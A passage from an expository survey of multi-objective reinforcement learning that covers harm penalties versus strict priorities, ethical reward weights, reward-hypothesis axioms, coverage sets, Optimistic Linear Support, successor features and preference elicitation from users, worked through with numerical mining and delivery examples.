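Suppose the delivery company gives strict priority to avoiding harm and can also stay idle, with a value of 0 and a harm of 0. The slow policy is best, because it does no harm and earns more than idling. It also scores highest under any harm penalty above 1.5. With finitely many policies, some penalty always works, because the designer can make it large enough that the smallest nonzero difference in harm outweighs the largest difference in value. Mixtures don't change this, since mixing in a worse policy can only lower the score.

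As with Griffin's notion of trumping, though, no penalty reproduces the whole ordering. A policy that is slow 999 times out of 1,000 and fast otherwise has a harm of 0.004 and a value of 4.006. Under strict priority, idling is better because it does no harm. A penalty gives the same ranking only if it is above 1,001.5. If the policy is fast once in a million deliveries, the penalty has to be above a million, and the required penalty grows without limit as fast deliveries become rarer.

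When the agent can choose from a continuous range, penalizing harm may not produce the policy that is best under strict priority. Suppose a vehicle driving at speed x earns a value of x and causes a harm of x². If avoiding harm has strict priority, the vehicle should stand still. If harm is instead given a penalty weight of λ, the vehicle maximizes x − λx², and its best speed is 1/(2λ), which is small when λ is large but never zero.

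### Computing a weight for ethical objectives

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) computes a sufficient weight instead of guessing one. The agent has its own objective and two ethical ones, a penalty for breaking norms and a reward for praiseworthy actions. The penalty and reward are separate so that the agent can't make up for breaking norms by doing praiseworthy things. A policy counts as ethical if it scores as high as possible on both, and the designer wants the ethical policy that does best on the agent's own objective.

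They prove that if at least one ethical policy exists, there is a weight w for which every best policy under the reward

own reward + w × (norm penalty + praise reward)

is one the designer wants. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, and for each unethical one, a large enough w makes it worse than some ethical policy. The largest of these weights therefore deals with all of them.

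The algorithm first finds the policies that are best for at least one value of w. It picks the ones with the highest ethical score from these, then solves for a w that makes them better than all the others in every state.

Take a robot that has to fetch medicine from a shop, with these made-up scores:

| Policy | Own objective | Ethical score |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the medicine | 10 | −5 |
| Jump the queue | 8 | −1 |
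| Wait and pay | 6 | 0 |

Stealing is best when w is below 0.5, jumping the queue is best between 0.5 and 2, and waiting is best above 2. A designer who compared only waiting and stealing might set w just above 0.8, where waiting beats stealing, and would get a robot that jumps the queue. The minor offence, jumping the queue, determines the required weight because it gains a lot for a small loss in ethical score.

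The theorem assumes that one policy can get the highest score on both ethical objectives. No such policy exists for an ambulance driver who can save a patient only by running a red light, if the designer rewards saving the patient and penalizes running the light. Somebody then has to rank the two objectives. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to several moral values in a chosen order. In their example, a self-driving vehicle learns different behaviour depending on how the designer orders safety, comfort and the vehicle's own progress.

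### The axioms behind a scalar reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which preferences a scalar reward can represent. They start from a user who compares gambles over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent observes and does. Four of their five conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used as the basis of expected utility theory:

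- Completeness: for any two gambles, the user prefers one or is indifferent between them. Having no opinion isn't allowed.
- Transitivity: a user who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the user prefers A to B, the user also prefers a gamble that gives A or C to one that gives B or C with the same probabilities.
- Continuity: if the user ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

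A user whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks gambles by the average of some utility function. The designer could then reward each step by how much it raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on the entire history, and standard algorithms need a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, closes this gap. It requires that adding the same step to the start of two futures multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor γ, which may depend on the step but not on the futures. For example, if two futures have utilities 10 and 4 and the added step has γ = 0.9, the difference shrinks from 6 to 5.4. With γ = 1 it stays at 6, so the user doesn't care which of two equally likely futures the step comes before.

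Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when there are a Markov reward r and a discount factor γ such that

utility(step, then future) = r(step) + γ(step) × utility(future)

A computer has checked the proof. The result also depends on how preferences between histories carry over to policies. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that Bowling and colleagues say a user prefers one policy to another when, from some point in time onwards, the user always prefers the first policy's outcomes. Abel and Ho consider this interpretation natural but not the only option.

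Under ESR, the preferences of the mining company's equal-parts customer satisfy the first four axioms, because the utility of each run is averaged, but they violate the fifth. With an empty warehouse, digging ten kilos of the first mineral and digging ten kilos of the second are both worth 0. After a day that has already produced ten kilos of the first, digging ten kilos of the second is worth 10, while digging ten more of the first is still worth 0. No factor turns a difference of 0 into a difference of 10, as the fifth axiom requires. Adding the stock to the state solves the problem, as before.

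### What constraints and strict priorities violate

A larger state doesn't help with a limit on average harm, because such a limit violates independence. The company prefers the slow policy to the fast one because the fast one breaks the limit. Suppose the company replaces each policy with a coin flip between that policy and the slow one. The slow policy is unchanged, with a value of 4, but the fast policy becomes an equal mixture of the two, which keeps to the limit and has a value of 7. The company now prefers the mixture, so its preference has reversed even though it mixed the slow policy equally into both options.

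The limit violates continuity too. The company ranks the equal mixture first, the slow policy second and the fast policy last. Consider a gamble between the equal mixture and the fast policy. If the fast policy has any chance, however small, the average harm is above 2 and the gamble is worse than the slow policy. If it has no chance, the gamble is just the equal mixture, which is better than the slow policy. So no probability makes the company indifferent between the gamble and the slow policy, as continuity requires. Bowling and colleagues give similar examples for both axioms.

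This can be taken as an argument against such limits. Suppose the company tosses its coin and it comes up "fast". If the company considers this delivery by itself, the expected harm is 4, so it should refuse. It would then toss again until the coin came up "slow", and never get the benefit of the mixture. The company can reply that the limit applies to all its deliveries together, and that the slow ones make up for this one. That is sensible, but it means the company cares about the whole series, and for a long series a running tally allows a fixed scalar reward.

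Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that animals have goals of this kind, such as gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget. They infer that no scalar reward can represent these goals. This follows if the budget limits the average risk. But they expect such budgets because bodily variables have lethal limits, and an animal reaches those within a single life. A reward that depends on the animal's current condition could directly penalize reaching those limits.

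They also question completeness, arguing that evolution produces organisms suited to different niches, and that nobody can rank these organisms on one scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related point that accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up goals that can't be compared or measured in common terms.

Strict priority satisfies independence, since mixing the same thing into two policies shrinks the differences between them but never reverses any. It violates only continuity. The company that puts avoiding harm first ranks slow above idle and idle above fast. Any gamble between slow and fast that gives fast a nonzero chance carries some harm, so it ranks below idle.

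### When two numbers are needed

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if we drop the continuity axiom of expected utility but keep the others, the user still ranks gambles by average utility, but each utility is a list of numbers compared in strict order, with later numbers only breaking ties. The theorem doesn't determine how long the list is.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a condition under which the utility vector has exactly two entries. They assume one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble without that risk. They also assume that the user's preferences among safe outcomes satisfy continuity and that the user isn't indifferent between all of them. The user then compares gambles first by the probability of avoiding the disaster and, if those probabilities are equal, by the expected utility of the safe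 outcomes.

For decisions over time, they also assume that past events don't affect preferences about the future. To compute the second number, the agent then multiplies each reward by the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. A reward of 10 counts as 9 if there is a 10% chance of disaster later. This is because all runs that end in disaster are equally bad, whatever the agent earned along the way.

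Shakerinava and colleagues then ask which familiar properties of best policies survive. With finitely many states and actions, and with discounting on every objective, a strict priority still allows a best policy that is deterministic, stationary and best from every starting point. Constrained problems can lose all of this except stationarity. Since strict priority gives up only continuity, these properties don't depend on that axiom. (The theorem doesn't directly cover their own model of disasters, in which the probability of safety isn't discounted.)

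Strict priorities suit only objectives that the user refuses to trade off, and such cases may be uncommon. A company that gave safety strict priority over deliveries would stop all deliveries to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident. The second objective would also hardly ever matter in practice, because it only breaks ties and two estimates of risk are almost never exactly equal. Some algorithms therefore let the agent fall slightly short on the first objective to improve the second.

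Shakerinava and colleagues also note that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the designer knows the environment and it doesn't change. In the shop example, a weight of 2.5 makes the robot wait its turn. But if the queue were longer, waiting might be worth only 1 to the robot instead of 6, while jumping the queue would still be worth 8. The weight would then have to be above 7, so a robot with a weight of 2.5 would jump the queue. With two separate scores and a strict priority on the ethical one, it would wait in both cases.

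## Weights unknown at training time

In the public transport example of Roijers and colleagues, the price of pollution credits changes daily, faster than the planner can compute new plans. How much this matters depends on whether the operator can still switch policies once the price is known.

### Acting before the weights are known

Suppose the mining company's joint site is richer than before and yields (6, 6), while site A still yields (10, 0) and site B (0, 10). The first mineral will sell for w and the second for 1 − w, where w is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The company must commit its equipment before it learns the prices.

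Since revenue is linear in the prices, only their average matters:

expected revenue = E[w] × first yield + (1 − E[w]) × second yield

The average of w is 0.5, so sites A and B earn 5 on average and the joint site earns 6. The designer can train the agent with a fixed reward of 0.5 per kilo of either mineral, and no other way of choosing in advance would earn more.

The designer has to average the actual prices, though. Roijers and colleagues scale weights to sum to one, which doesn't change the best site on any single day but can distort an average over days. Suppose the minerals sell for 18 and 2 euros on half the days and for 1 and 9 euros on the others. The average prices are 9.5 and 5.5 euros, so site A earns 95 euros and the joint site 90. Scaling each day's prices first gives (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which average to (0.5, 0.5) and wrongly favor the joint site.

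The calculation also assumes that prices and yields vary independently. Suppose a mine yields ten kilos in good years, when a glut pushes the price down to 1 euro a kilo, and nothing in bad years, when the price is 3 euros. If good and bad years are equally common, the average price times the average yield is 10 euros, but the mine earns an average of 5 euros a year. The designer can correct this by adding the type of year to the state and using the expected price for that type of year in the reward.

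A designer who is uncertain about a non-linear utility function can likewise average the possible functions and treat the average as the known function. This removes the uncertainty but none of the difficulties of non-linear utility.

### What a later choice is worth

Now suppose the company learns the prices before it commits its equipment.

| Weight on the first mineral | Best site | Average revenue in this range |
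|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | B | 8 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Joint site | 6 |
| Above 0.6 | A | 8 |

Its average revenue is 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.6. An agent trained on the average prices always goes to the joint site and earns 6, which is 1.6 less. Changing the fixed reward for each mineral wouldn't help, because no policy that ignores the prices averages more than 6.

Rough information can be worth almost as much as the exact price. If the company learns only which mineral will be more expensive, it can use the average weight given that information, which is 0.75 for the more expensive one. It then chooses site A or B on that basis and earns 7.5. But if the company already knows that w will lie between 0.4 and 0.6, learning the exact price is worth nothing, because the joint site is best throughout that range. A fixed reward loses value only when different policies are best under the weights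 that are still possible.

### Weights as beliefs about a hidden objective

The weights can also stand for probabilities. Suppose only one of the two minerals will have any value, at 1 euro a kilo, and the company thinks it will be the first with probability w. Site A then has an expected revenue of 10w, site B of 10(1 − w) and the joint site of 6, as before.

White and Kim used this idea in 1980 to translate the problem into a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent can't see the whole state and keeps track of how likely each possibility is. Roijers and colleagues explain the translation in their survey. Here the agent sees everything except which objective is the true one, and it never receives any evidence about that. For runs of a fixed length, the best policy for each belief is also the best policy for the corresponding weights.

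The translation also explains why information about the weights can't lower expected utility. On a graph of revenue against w, each policy is a straight line, and the highest attainable revenue follows the top line at each point, forming a bowl. The company can earn 8 at w = 0.2 and at w = 0.8, but only 6 at w = 0.5. It can therefore expect 8 if it will learn which of the two weights applies before choosing a policy, but only 6 if it has to act on their average.

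The translation has practical drawbacks. The designer needs an algorithm that finds the best policy for every belief, but many planners work from a single starting belief. Roijers and colleagues also point out that general algorithms waste effort because they allow for evidence that never arrives. When runs have no end, no algorithm can solve every partially observable problem, although the original problem with linear weights can be solved exactly.

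### Coverage sets

The designer needs a coverage set to make use of weights that become known only after training. A convex coverage set contains a best policy for every weighted sum of the objectives, and in the mining example it consists of the three sites. Once the prices are known, the company multiplies each stored value vector by them and runs the policy with the highest total.

A coverage set can leave out a policy that is best for some weights, as long as another policy in the set does equally well there. For example, an equal mixture of site A and the joint site yields (8, 3). This mixture is among the best policies at w = 0.6, but the company never needs it because site A and the joint site are also worth 6 there. Randomizing allows infinitely many such mixtures, but three policies are enough to cover all the weights.

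A convex coverage set is also enough when utility is a non-linear function of average outcomes, as long as utility never falls when an objective improves and the user accepts mixtures of policies. Otherwise, the set may leave out the policy the user wants, such as choosing the poorer joint site that yielded (4, 4).

Rodriguez-Soto (2026) points out in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that the search for a set that serves every utility function rests on two assumptions. The first is that a utility function can represent any preference, but none can represent strict priorities. The second is that every utility function has a best policy, which can be false even with finitely many states and actions. Suppose the delivery company must keep average harm strictly below 2. Using the fast policy 49% of the time is good and 49.9% is better, but 50% breaks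 the rule, so no policy is best. Weighted sums always have a best policy when there are finitely many states and actions.

### Optimistic Linear Support

There are infinitely many possible weights, so the designer can't train a policy for each. In their survey, Roijers and colleagues remarked that it would be a nontrivial result to cover all of them with a finite number of ordinary training runs. Optimistic Linear Support, which Roijers later helped to develop, does this. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, describe the procedure:

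1. Train one policy for each extreme weight setting, where a single objective counts and the others don't.
2. Find the corner weights, where the best policy in the set changes from one to another.
3. For each corner, calculate an optimistic limit on how much a new policy could gain there.
4. Train a policy for the corner with the largest possible gain, and add it to the set if it is new.
5. Recalculate the corners and repeat until none are left to test.

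In the mining example, this takes five training runs.

| Run | Weight w | Result | Corners still to test, with the largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Site A | None yet |
| 2 | 0 | Site B | 0.5 (gain up to 5) |
| 3 | 0.5 | Joint site | 0.4 and 0.6 (up to 0.8 each) |
| 4 | 0.6 | No improvement | 0.4 (up to 0.8) |
| 5 | 0.4 | No improvement | None |

The designer can work out the possible gains from earlier runs. The first two show that no policy yields more than ten kilos of either mineral. The best conceivable policy would therefore yield (10, 10), which is worth 10 at w = 0.5, while sites A and B are each worth 5 at that weight. The third run shows that no policy is worth more than 6 at equal weights, so the two yields can't total more than 12. At w = 0.6, the best conceivable yield is then (10, 2), which is worth 6.8, compared with the 6 already available.

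Cheng proved a theorem in 1988 that lets the designer safely ignore all weights between the corners. Between two neighbouring corners, the revenue from the stored policies follows a straight line, while the highest revenue any policy could earn follows a line that is straight or sags in the middle. The gap between them is therefore largest at one of the two corners, so if no new policy raises revenue at any corner, none raises it at any other weight.

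The number of training runs is at most roughly proportional to the number of policies in the finished set plus the number of corners, which here is three plus two. A designer who can tolerate a loss of 0.8 could stop after the third run. If each run finds a policy within some margin of the best, the finished set is within that margin of the best for all weights.

A grid of evenly spaced weights offers no such check. If the joint site yielded (5.2, 5.2), it would be the best choice only between 0.48 and 0.52, and a grid of 20 weights from 0 to 1 would miss it. Optimistic Linear Support would still find it in the third run. (The company would lose at most 0.2 without it, so a narrow gap in a grid may not matter much.)

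### Spacing weights along a smooth front

When the agent can vary its behaviour continuously, the convex coverage set may contain infinitely many policies, and the designer has to use a sample of them. Evenly spaced weights usually give an uneven sample. Suppose the company can divide its effort between the minerals in any proportion, so that its best yields lie on a quarter circle with a radius of ten kilos. Weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 divide the quarter circle into arcs of about 18, 27, 27 and 18 degrees. Equal arcs would require weights of about 0, 0.29, 0.5, 0.71 and 1.

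Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, calculate such weights by measuring how far the outcome moves along the front as the weight goes from 0 to 1, then picking the weights that divide this distance into equal parts. The designer usually doesn't know the front in advance, so they train policies for a first set of weights, add up the straight-line distances between neighbouring outcomes to estimate length along the front, and use the estimate to choose better weights for the next round. For two objectives and under certain conditions, the error in this estimate shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor, which falls to about a quarter of its size when the number of weights doubles.

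One condition is that any change in the weight changes the outcome. The three mining sites don't meet it, because the outcome stays the same over a range of weights and then jumps. In reinforcement learning, Jiang and colleagues meet the smoothness conditions by penalizing the agent for straying from a reference policy. In tests on small choice problems, simulated control tasks and language models, their method gave more even coverage than earlier methods with the same training budget.

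Even spacing depends on the units, however. If the company recorded the second mineral in grams and the first in kilos, nearly all the length of the front would come from the second mineral, and the middle of five evenly spaced policies would yield about 5 kilos of it instead of 7.1. Even spacing is most useful for people who will look through the options without stating weights. For users with definite weights, a better guide is the utility they lose between neighbouring policies, which Optimistic Linear Support limits directly.

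### Successor features

A designer can sometimes cover more weights without training more policies. Suppose the company digs for two seasons. In the first it can add (6, 0) or (0, 2), and in the second (2, 0) or (0, 6). It has trained one policy for each mineral, which yield (8, 0) and (0, 8). With both weights at 0.5, each policy is worth only 4.

The agent can store separate estimates for each objective, one set for every combination of an action and a policy to follow afterwards. These are called successor features. At the start of the first season they are:

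| Action now | Then follow the policy for the first mineral | Then follow the policy for the second mineral |
|---|---|---|
| Dig the first mineral | (8, 0), worth 4 | (6, 6), worth 6 |
| Dig the second mineral | (2, 2), worth 2 | (0, 8), worth 4 |

The agent takes the action with the highest entry in the table, so it digs the first mineral. It repeats the comparison in the second season, digs the second mineral, and ends with (6, 6), which neither stored policy could achieve. This rule is called generalized policy improvement. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored one if the estimates are correct.

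An agent that chooses actions using policies trained for a single mineral may not find the best policy. Suppose it can dig at A for (10, 0), dig at B for (0, 10), or drive to a third site where it can dig (7, 0), (0, 7) or (6, 6). The single-mineral policies would take (7, 0) or (0, 7) at the third site. At equal weights, the drive therefore seems to be worth 3.5, so the agent digs at A or B for 5 when it could have driven to the third site and taken (6, 6), which is worth 6.

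Alegre and colleagues prove that the rule always gives a best policy if the stored policies form a convex coverage set, and they use Optimistic Linear Support to build one. They also show that successor features are the same as value vectors with one entry per objective, so research on the two had addressed the same problem. For an incomplete set, they bound the loss in terms of the distance to the nearest weights used in training, but the bound can be loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, reward vectors of length at most 1 and weights a distance of 0.1 away, the bound is 20, while the total discounted reward vector of any policy has length at most 100.

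The method did better in practice than this limit suggests. In a version of Deep Sea Treasure where weighted sums can reach many of the treasures, three trained policies were enough to reproduce the convex coverage set. With a simulated robot arm and four targets, the method solved the problem after five policies, while its competitors still had not solved it after fifteen. One competitor always trained for the weights under which its current policies did worst, and it stopped once that worst case could no longer improve, even though results for users with other weights still could.

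### One policy that takes the weights as input

A designer can train one neural network that receives the weights along with the state, instead of storing several policies. During training, the agent gets new weights at the start of each run and earns the weighted sum of its rewards. At execution, the user enters the actual weights.

As with prices that change from year to year, adding the weights to the state restores a kind of fixed scalar reward. In the mining example, the best policy then chooses the right site at every price and earns the full 7.6. The designer needs to know the objectives and the range of possible weights in advance, but not the weights themselves. But a single network has to learn many behaviours, and it may learn some of them badly.

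The network can fail by behaving nearly the same way whatever weights the user enters. Ambadkar and colleagues found that several earlier methods collapsed to a single policy on a simulated humanoid robot. To counter this, they add a penalty that pushes the agent to behave more differently when the weights differ more. Without it, their own method also collapsed on the humanoid. The penalty could do harm in problems where different weights have the same best choice. For example, site A is best at both w = 0.7 and w = 0.9, so the agent has no reason to act differently.

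After 5 million steps of training, their method had an average utility of 398 on a four-legged robot with two objectives, compared with 216 for the best competitor. On a building-control task with nine objectives, its lead was only about 2%, and three of the five competitors didn't finish within five days. A method that combines linear support with generalized policy improvement didn't finish any of their tasks in that time. Chen and colleagues report results for it on similar robots, though, so the implementation or hardware may be part of the reason.

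In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) adapted that method to a simulated truck on a three-lane highway. They scored safety, driver time and energy use in money, so a user can change the weights when wages or energy prices change. After a million training steps, they tested 500 weight settings with five runs each. As a check, they calculated that a truck driving at constant speed would have the lowest cost, 3.68 euros for three kilometres, at about 24 metres per second. On an empty road the learned policies closely matched the calculated costs, and in traffic the best of them reached the same cost per metre.

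The empty road also left a gap in the middle of the range of trade-offs. Slow trucks ran out of time before reaching the target, so they all had nearly the same driver cost, and only the ones using the least energy stayed on the front. Crashes distorted the costs too, because a truck that crashes early uses little energy or driver time, so Pathare and colleagues left out every policy that had a collision in the test. But five runs without a crash are weak evidence of safety, since a policy that crashes in 40% of its runs would complete all five without a crash about 8% of the time. Their rule for choosing training weights is a heuristic adaptation of the one in Optimistic Linear Support, so that method's guarantees don't carry over. They also tested only highway driving.

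### Weights and objectives that change during use

In some applications the weights keep changing while the agent works, and there is no time to build a coverage set first. Preparing for weights that may never occur takes time away from the current ones. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure the total utility the agent loses, including while it is learning.

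In 2005, Natarajan and Tadepalli proposed storing the old policy and its value vector whenever the weights change. The agent then continues training from whichever stored policy is best under the new weights. This saves a lot of relearning, but their method keeps its estimates in tables, which is impractical when the agent's input is camera images.

Abels and colleagues use a network that takes the weights as input. Such networks usually learn from a store of recent experience, which causes problems when the weights change. If the first mineral has been expensive for months, the store contains almost nothing about mining the second. Abels and colleagues therefore also keep a separate store of complete runs with widely differing return vectors. Each time they train the network on an experience, they do so for both the current weights and weights used earlier, so that it retains old policies.

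They tested this on a simulated mine cart that receives images of its surroundings and must collect two kinds of ore while saving fuel. The possible weights fall into seven regions, each with its own best policy. In one region, fuel use is weighted so heavily that the cart should collect nothing. Only their network both adapted quickly to rare, sudden weight changes and reached the best policies when the weights changed regularly. The store of varied runs improved every algorithm they tried.

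If there is time to prepare, training a coverage set of policies avoids most of the relearning when the weights change. Alegre and colleagues trained such a set, then changed the weights every 10,000 steps without warning. Their agent combined the stored policies and always did as well as or better than the alternatives. An ordinary agent, which had to relearn its estimates after each change, struggled to keep up.

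All of these methods assume a fixed list of objectives. Chen and colleagues go further by borrowing from reward-free learning, in which an agent prepares for any reward function. Their agent learns a policy for each of a wide range of numerical codes, together with a formula that turns a reward function into a code. An existing reward-free method did poorly on problems with several objectives, probably because it spent too little time in the situations relevant to those problems. Chen and colleagues therefore used randomly chosen weights to guide the agent's exploration.

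Chen and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots with up to five objectives. After 3 million steps per task, it matched or beat the best alternatives. When they trained it on only a few weight settings, one for each objective alone and one with equal weights, its results hardly changed, while those of the two strongest competitors dropped noticeably. An agent trained on two objectives for a hopping robot also handled three or four, including jump height, without retraining. However, the designer must be able to calculate the new reward for situations the agent has already recorded in order to compute the new code. Chen and colleagues add that the method still needs better exploration for complex tasks and tasks where rewards are rare.

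## Decision support and learning the utility by asking

After a system computes a coverage set, someone has to pick a policy from it. If the weights are market prices, the operator only has to compare the policies' weighted sums. In decision support, the users have no such formula, and their choice is the first evidence of what they want.

### Choosing between actual options

*What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) uses water management on the Nile as an example. Ethiopia's large new dam could hold back water that Sudan and Egypt need downstream. The countries therefore have to agree on how much water to release from four reservoirs at the start of each month for 20 years, a total of 960 decisions. The objectives include avoiding water shortages in Egypt and Sudan and generating electricity in Egypt and Ethiopia.

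To write a scalar reward, a designer would have to ask how much electricity in Ethiopia makes up for a given water shortage in Sudan. A minister who can't answer that may still be able to say which of two complete plans is better.

Osika and colleagues cite findings that people often work out their preferences only when they have to choose, and that these preferences depend on the context. These findings support waiting to ask until real options are available. But they also suggest that which plans are shown could influence the choice, so the choice may not reveal a utility function that existed beforehand.

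*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that people find it unnatural to rate things with numbers, and that their ratings change with their mood. Comparisons such as "I prefer film A to film B" are easier and more consistent over time. This evidence favours comparisons over ratings, but it is not a reason to show only achievable options, since people can also compare two imaginary plans. The paper gives other reasons for that restriction, namely that impossible options could raise false hopes and waste the user's time.

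### When there are too many options to read

With five objectives, a solution set can contain hundreds of policies. A common chart shows each policy as a line across parallel axes, one for each objective, but hundreds of lines are hard to tell apart. Plotting each pair of objectives takes 6 charts for four objectives and 45 for ten. Software can reduce all the objectives to two or three dimensions, but this distorts the distances between policies.

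Grouping similar policies can help, but policies with similar scores may behave differently. For example, two reservoir policies with similar average results can carry very different risks of disaster. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, therefore group policies by both scores and behaviour. They run each policy 50 times and pick out the five states where the choice of action matters most, measured by the gap between the best and worst actions' expected returns. They then search for groupings that are compact and well separated in scores, behaviour or both, and let the user choose among these groupings.

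In the one set of 12 driving policies examined in detail, all 12 avoided collisions, so the main trade-off was between speed and keeping to the right. The match between groups based on scores and groups based on behaviour was mostly little better than chance. For example, three fast policies had similar scores, but two overtook flexibly while the third stayed far behind the vehicle in front. The method's groupings were clearly better than a standard method's in one of four test problems and about as good in the other three. These tests measured the quality of the groups, not whether the groups help people choose better policies.

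When a decision affects several groups of people, the designer can also shorten the list of policies by considering which ideas of fairness the users might hold. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim et al., 2025) uses a family of utility functions that runs from the average of everyone's outcomes to the outcome of the worst-off, and computes small sets of policies that contain a nearly optimal one for every function in the family. Suppose one water plan gives two regions (10, 2) and another gives them (5, 5). The first has the higher average, 6 against 5, and the second is better for the worst-off region. A designer who can accept an average one sixth lower needs to show only the second plan. But if the regions disagree about fairness, someone still has to decide whose view should count.

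### Learning the utility from comparisons

The system can ask the user to compare a few policies instead of showing the whole set, then use the answers to estimate the utility of the rest. Zintgraf and colleagues do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the utility of every possible list of scores and how uncertain each estimate is. They assume that similar scores have similar utilities, so each answer also provides information about nearby options. The utility function doesn't have to be a weighted sum or follow any other particular formula.

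The method works as follows:

1. Start with a rough guess. Since more of each objective is better, Zintgraf and colleagues begin with a weighted sum with equal weights.
2. Ask the user to compare two policies from the set.
3. Update the estimates, allowing for mistakes. The model adds random noise to both utilities before comparing them. If the utilities differ by 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the user picks the better policy 76% of the time.
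4. Add comparisons whose answers are obvious. Every policy is at least as good as an imaginary one with the worst score on every objective, and no better than one with the best score on each.
5. Choose the next policy to ask about, and repeat until the user is satisfied.

In the fifth step, the system calculates each policy's expected improvement over the best one so far, counting a worse result as zero. Suppose the best so far has a utility of 5. A policy that is almost certainly worth 5.1 has an expected improvement of 0.1. A second policy, with an estimated utility of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2, is probably worse than the best so far but could be much better, and its expected improvement is about 0.57. The system therefore asks about the second policy.

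Zintgraf and colleagues also tried different kinds of question. With pairwise questions, the user compares the current favourite with one new policy. If the first favourite keeps winning, the system never learns how the others compare with each other. With ranking questions, the user inserts each new policy into an ordered list, so the system learns the full order.

In simulations with five objectives, ranking generally led to the best policies and pairwise questions led to the worst, especially when the simulated users made many mistakes. The initial weighted sum improved results early on but made them worse later, so Zintgraf and colleagues dropped it after five questions.

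They then gave 50 people descriptions of what an imaginary person wanted from a job, and one minute per type of question to find a good offer. Participants answered about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 ranking questions and reached similar utility either way. Each ranking answer provided more information but took longer, and most participants still preferred ranking.

Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam also used the system to choose settings for a busy area. Of 256 simulated settings, scored on 11 objectives such as delays and queue lengths, 75 were not dominated by any other. The experts stopped after 20 and 22 pairwise questions and chose different settings. When they answered ranking questions instead, they stopped after 8 and 12 and chose the same one. At least one expert's choice therefore depended on the type of question, so the method doesn't always recover one stable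 utility function.

### Learning about the world and the user together

So far, what each policy achieves has been given. In interactive decision support, the system has to learn this while also learning what the user wants. Researchers often study this with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a random reward vector. They measure regret, the total utility lost compared with always picking the best option.

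Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, build on Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a random guess from its current beliefs and acts as if the guess were true. An earlier version, interactive Thompson sampling, assumed that the utility was a weighted sum. Their new algorithm, GUTS, uses a Gaussian process instead. In each round, GUTS goes through these steps:

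1. It draws a plausible average reward vector for every option and removes the dominated ones.
2. It draws two plausible utility functions and finds the best option under each.
3. If the two functions favour different options, and the recorded rewards of those options differ by more than chance would explain, it asks the user which is better.
4. It picks the favourite of the first function and records the reward.

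The second step keeps the questions relevant because the agent asks only when its uncertainty about the user could change its choice. As answers accumulate, the two functions agree more often and the agent asks less.

One test had five options, with average rewards of (0, 0.8), (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4), (0.8, 0) and (0.9, 0.1). Utility was 6.25 times the product of the two averages, so the balanced option, (0.4, 0.4), was worth 1 and the next best about 0.56. No weighted sum ranks the balanced option first, and interactive Thompson sampling kept losing utility. GUTS learned to pick the balanced option, and its regret came close to that of an agent that knew the utility function from the start. GUTS also kept its regret low when utility was the smaller of the two scores, as it is for the mining company's equal-parts customer.

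However, this benchmark counts only single options. An agent that alternated between (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) would average (0.5, 0.5). A user who applied the same utility function to the average over all rounds would value it at about 1.56, more than the best single option.

On random problems with 20 options and two objectives, GUTS had 5.8% more regret after 1,500 rounds than an agent that was given the utility function. Roijers and colleagues also added a wait between questions, because real users are not always free to answer.

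| Minimum wait, in rounds | Questions asked, compared with no wait | Extra regret after 500 rounds, compared with a known utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 19% |
| 10 | 64% | 25% |
| 20 | 45% | 39% |

Noise in the answers hardly mattered when it was 2% or 10% of the best option's utility. At 20%, a series of wrong answers sometimes made the agent switch to a worse option. The agent also fell further behind one that knew the utility function when there were four or six objectives. All these tests used simulated users whose utility functions never changed.

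Some services have to learn the tastes of many users at once. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) treats each user's utility as a weighted sum with unknown weights. The agent can learn about the options and the users separately because a user's tastes don't affect the options. For example, a guest's tastes don't affect a hotel's location or price. But the agent also observes a numerical utility after each choice, which requires more of users than a comparison does.

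### When to ask

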